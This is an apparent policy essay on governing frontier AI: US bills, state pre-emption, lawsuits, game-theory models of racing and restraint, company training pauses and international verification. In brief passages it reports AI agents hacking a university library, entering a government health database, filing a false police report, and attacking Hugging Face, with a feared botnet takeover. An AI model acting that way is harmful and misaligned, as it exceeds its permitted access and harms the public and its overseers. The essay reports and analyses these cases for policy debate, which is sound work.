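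Car regulation is a less demanding model. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the government crash-tests some of the cars, publishes the results and can require recalls. State AI laws also leave most of the checking to companies, but they lack the common standards and public tests that would let anyone judge whether the checking was good enough.

### What Congress might change

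Several bills would let the federal government block a model. The November 2026 elections improved the bills' chances by giving Democrats majorities in both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts these majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 10 November, comes closest to requiring approval before sale. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats, and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but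 could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

That last rule protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the agency had too few testers. Even 60 days is less than the eleven weeks METR spent on its study of Anthropic. The review comes before release or deployment, so regulators would have to decide whether "deployment" includes internal use.

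The proposed FRONTIER Act plainly covers internal use. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This is an emergency power, and companies wouldn't otherwise need permission. The bill's audits and incident reports matter because the Secretary would have to learn of the danger while it was still imminent.

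The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and ban the release of superintelligence. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research, which Claude arguably already has, so the ban's scope depends heavily on whether a system must meet every criterion or only some. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, plans to push a narrower bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

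Like most legislation, all of these bills, and any law based on Amodei's principles, would need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. If everyone voted and the Democrats were united, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. A strict law before 2029 therefore needs either substantial Republican support or Trump to change his mind.

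### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress also has to decide whether a national AI law should displace state laws on the same subject, which is called federal pre-emption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the administration has kept trying to block them. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

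In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the federal moves is a statute. The state laws therefore still stand unless a court rules otherwise. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had decided the lawsuits against the original.

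As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, proposed a federal "floor" that would leave stricter state laws in force. She is also adding audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't accepted the changes, so the bill could lose some of the Republican votes it needs if it includes the floor.

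Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because differing state rules are expensive, particularly for small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Both spoke at a debate that Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

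Schruers's argument is reasonable for AI law in general, because states enacted 131 AI bills in 2025. It is weaker for frontier safety, where California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that mostly exempt small firms. California also lets companies meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar provision in Illinois. A strong federal law would remove much of the duplication without pre-empting state laws, but a weak one that pre-empted them could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

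### Lawsuits to stop development

Some groups are asking courts to impose limits that legislatures haven't. On 12 November four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents trying to hack a university library, getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

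The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They rely partly on the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's suggestion in 2025 of a 25% chance that AI development leads to disaster, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

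Complying with SB 53 is not a complete defence for the companies, because its duties add to those in other laws. The nonprofits still have a difficult case. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property, although an organisation can sometimes count what it spent responding to the conduct. A judge would also have to define "more capable", monitor secret research and decide whether such a large question belongs in court.

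State governments have made narrower requests. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, in a case that began over harm to children. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models, but it has since resumed. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

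Nobody can ensure that with today's methods, so such an order would work as a ban until alignment research improved. It would also bind only OpenAI, so competitors could carry on. Florida's request for outside oversight is easier for a court to grant and supervise, because a judge could appoint a monitor without having to decide when a model is aligned.

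## Can companies and countries hold back while they compete?

A company that slows down alone, whether by choice or by court order, may fall behind its competitors. Whether competitors can all hold back depends largely on how much each would gain by racing while the others waited.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell shows A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. In the first table, a developer that races alone wins the market.

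| Prisoner's Dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

Now suppose a developer racing alone might lose control of its system and suffer the damage along with everyone else. That risk lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.

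| Stag Hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still races if it expects B to race, but it now prefers to hold back if it expects B to hold back. Let q be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 3q to A on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so holding back is better when q is above one half.

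In the Stag Hunt, trust or verification can be enough, because a developer that is sure its competitor will hold back has no reason to cheat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A scores one point more by racing for every value of q, so even perfect information about B would not restrain A. The developers would also need a penalty that lowers a cheat's score by more than one point on average. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty for those caught has to exceed two points.

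Developers repeatedly choose whether to hold back or race, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Suppose developers A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma every month, and B starts racing once it catches A cheating. A gains one point for each month its cheating goes undetected and loses two for each month afterwards. That should deter A unless it expects to win outright before B notices, and AI that rapidly improved itself would make such a win more plausible.

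### Conitzer's model

In his November 2026 analysis, Conitzer derives the payoffs from the size of the danger. Two players each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1, and the other gets nothing from it. Each process causes expected damage r to both players, so if both start, each player's expected damage is 2r.

Under these assumptions, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does, so each player does better by starting when r is below 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2r. When r is above one half, that is less than the 0 each gets if neither starts.

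| Expected damage r | Both start | Only one starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4 for the starter, −1/4 for the other | Both start and both benefit |
| 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4 and −3/4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2 and −3/2 | Neither starts |

The Prisoner's Dilemma arises only when r is between one half and 1. When r is above 1, a player that understood the danger would hold back out of self-interest, even without an agreement.

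The result changes if the damage isn't additive. Perhaps recursive self-improvement either ends humanity or doesn't, and a second process adds no risk. With r at 3/2, a player then gets −1/2 by starting, whether or not the other starts, and −3/2 by holding back while the other starts. This is a Stag Hunt, and it matches the common argument for racing that somebody else will take the risk anyway, so one might as well have the benefits.

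In this version, with r above 1, holding back is better when there is more than a 1/r chance that the other player will hold back. That threshold is two thirds when r is 3/2 and a tenth when r is 10, so players need less trust in each other when they agree that the danger is greater. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between damage that adds up fully and damage that doesn't add up at all.

He compares the players to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both are used to lighting small candles, so when only large ones are on sale, each expects the other to light those too. He suspects that AI companies likewise expect each other to race because they have always raced with weaker systems.

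In the model, both players agree on r, but real companies don't. If one company puts r at 1/4, it will start even if its competitor puts r at 3/2. If the damage isn't cumulative, the competitor then has a reason to follow.

It also leaves out differences in how carefully the players would proceed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the example of a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it leads and 60% if a competitor does. To that company, stopping alone would seem to make a good outcome less likely. Several companies can each believe they are the safest, but at most one of them can be right.

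### What companies have done so far

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, reasoning like a company that expects its competitors to race. But within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had held back some of their work without any agreement.

For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release, and it did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), says the pause applied only to higher-risk training environments (the sets of tasks on which models practise).

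In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The company later said that this came at a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether its competitors followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month and before it released the replacement, Google released several Gemini 4 models and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2.

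These pauses followed security incidents, so they say little about whether a company will hold back when racing looks profitable.

Anthropic's six-week delay of its next pretraining run is a better test of whether companies can hold back while they compete. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei says no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it.

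*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software developer's newsletter Tech Trenches, is sceptical of Anthropic's 30 November announcement. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for training or can check when it starts. The announcement was also not entirely new, because Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The developer accepts that the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

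Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. That is plausible for a company with several unreleased models. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by checking the original schedule and what the computers were used for during the delay.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic may have given up more. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

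### The staff letter and Amodei's September essay

Some of the people who build the models support the call to slow down together. Amodei's September essay links its central phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company staff. Staff have some power because companies compete to hire them. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice.

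Companies have more reason to hold back if being careful helps them attract better researchers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a recruiting advantage worth more than one point would make holding back the better choice whatever the competitor did. Nobody has shown that the advantage is that large, and high pay or a chance to work on the best model could outweigh it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for becoming more cautious. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

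He argues that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so he doesn't see that year's calls for a pause as simply ahead of their time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are informative enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a ninth of a year, which helps explain why he wants other companies to slow down too.

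His plan has three steps. Each company admits embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He warns that some forms of cooperation between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is the obvious problem, because it generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

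Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. In June his company, OpenAI, had said that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, while Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 30 November OpenAI was calling for shared standards so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

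Tech Trenches dismisses a company's promise to slow down only if every competitor does, arguing that one of them never will. This objection is fair if the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they are in a Stag Hunt, a conditional promise is sensible, and it can work if each company can check that the others have kept theirs.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubts that Amodei wants to be held to any such promise. In June, before Anthropic delayed its pretraining run, he told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

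### The case against holding back

President Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI and calls the technology "almost completely good", though he accepts that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He thinks rules could destroy much of AI's potential, which is a larger version of the concern about delayed benefits.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips. In GZERO Media's *What Jensen Huang’s return means for Trump and China*, political scientist Ian Bremmer described Huang's November return to the job as a win for Trump and for executives who want fewer restrictions. Nvidia has also invested billions of dollars in companies that buy its chips. Huang defends these investments, saying they finance genuine demand, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows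 to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). If he is right, a slowdown would keep customers from getting something they want. It would also cost Nvidia sales, so his view deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's support for rules that Anthropic can afford.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, thinks companies can decide for themselves when to wait. In September he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

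A company has good reason to delay a model that would mainly harm its own business, but less reason when most of the harm would fall on others. In Conitzer's model, each player weighs only the damage to itself, so both can start when r is 3/4 and end up worse off. VOA reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path".

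The most common argument against restraint is that China would win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Transformer argues that technology companies have used this fear to lobby for lighter regulation and military contracts. Those motives don't make the fear baseless. Anthropic, which wants more regulation, also says democracies must lead in AI. It thinks they can because they have far more computing power, partly thanks to export controls on chips.

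How long the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead. Amodei usually puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most. With a lead of that size, American companies could halve their pace for one to two years before China caught up, if Chinese companies moved at the previous American pace. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the real lead is larger and doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. Both men want tighter chip controls, which could make the lead last longer.

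If China's spies can steal American models or the methods behind them, as Lifland and colleagues expect, faster American progress can help China too. Winning the race would also be worth little if nobody could control the winning system.

None of this answers the fear if a slowdown lasts many years, which would need China's cooperation. Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. That objection wouldn't apply to a verified pause that included those authoritarian states, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support one.

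### What an international agreement would need

In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a joint slowdown, saying that all the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Scientific American reports that Anthropic cited agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, both the United States and China would have to join, and the proposal is part of a broader Anthropic strategy that includes defence work. That interpretation suggests how much suspicion inspectors would have to overcome.

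Inspectors would start by **counting chips**, because they need to know how much computing power each country has. They could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips they find in data centres. Suppose a country hides a tenth of its chips. In Greenblatt's equation for software progress, a project with a tenth of the computing power for experiments and the same research labour moves about 35% as fast. The true figure would probably be lower, because AI researchers also need chips to run on. But if the agreement slowed legal projects to a quarter of their former pace, the hidden project could eventually overtake them.

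**Inspecting data centres** would show whether the declared chips were doing permitted work. If a country had 200 large sites and inspectors visited 20 at random each month, a site breaking the rules would have a 10% chance of a visit each month and a 72% chance of at least one visit over a year. Inspectors would also have to recognise a forbidden training run. They could check which jobs ran and how many chips each used, but developers would worry that this exposed their methods to a rival country.

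**Protecting whistleblowers** could expose sites that inspectors don't know about. If a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that somebody does is 87%. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance that anyone reports it falls to 18%. It would also be 18% if each person's chance stayed at 1% but AI took over most of the work and only 20 people remained, so this safeguard would weaken as AI research became more automated.

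Governments would need to agree on **penalties for breaches** in advance. They could demand an extra inspection, cut off chip supplies or resume their own training. Each response takes time, so a country close to a decisive advantage might accept the penalty. A severe automatic response would deter cheating better, but would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

The Toda Peace Institute proposes that the United Nations help design verification and authorise a body to restrict the most dangerous systems. It argues that an agreement among democracies alone would leave out countries that face the same risks. A broader body might have more legitimacy but could take longer to set up. The United States and China also control most of what inspectors would need to see.

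### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a detailed scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. In this scenario, developers publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders.

Publishing the research is meant to let governments see what developers are doing and enforce limits on it. It is also meant to prevent a small group from secretly gaining control of the only superintelligent systems, which the forecasters fear almost as much as losing control of the AI. But a secret project could use the published research to start near the frontier and would then need only hidden chips, so Plan A depends heavily on finding those chips.

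To enforce the deal, countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The name recalls nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it. Here each side would target the other's computers rather than its cities. That is less terrible, but a government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret project might still start a war.

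Plan A calls itself a recommendation, not a prediction, and even in its scenario governments act "only in the nick of time". It admits that predicting how a policy would work in a world close to superhuman AI is like predicting how to fight World War 3, only with less precedent. It presents a scenario anyway, on the view that most proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe them succeeding. That makes the scenario worth taking seriously as a test of what an agreement involves, but it can't show how likely success is, because it describes a case where the plan succeeds.

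An agreement in 2029 could also come two years after it was most needed. Lifland and Halstead, who helped write *AI 2040*, now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately slowed. The AI Futures Project says it would like governments to act soon because it doesn't know how much time remains.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

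Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

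Before the US and Chinese leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries planned to compare how they test advanced models before release. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings and keep the technology under human control.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contained the military agreement. The two governments could therefore later disagree about what they had promised.

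An incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and comparing tests might help both sides agree on how large the danger is. Such contacts matter if the countries are in a Stag Hunt, where each would hold back if it had reason to expect the other to do the same. But the announced measures don't limit training or let either country inspect the other's data centres. Trump opposes "globalist regulation", so inspections seem very unlikely soon, and Bessent says the United States will keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Washington could offer to ease those restrictions in exchange for inspections, but the restrictions also give Beijing a reason to suspect that it is being asked to slow down so that America can stay ahead.
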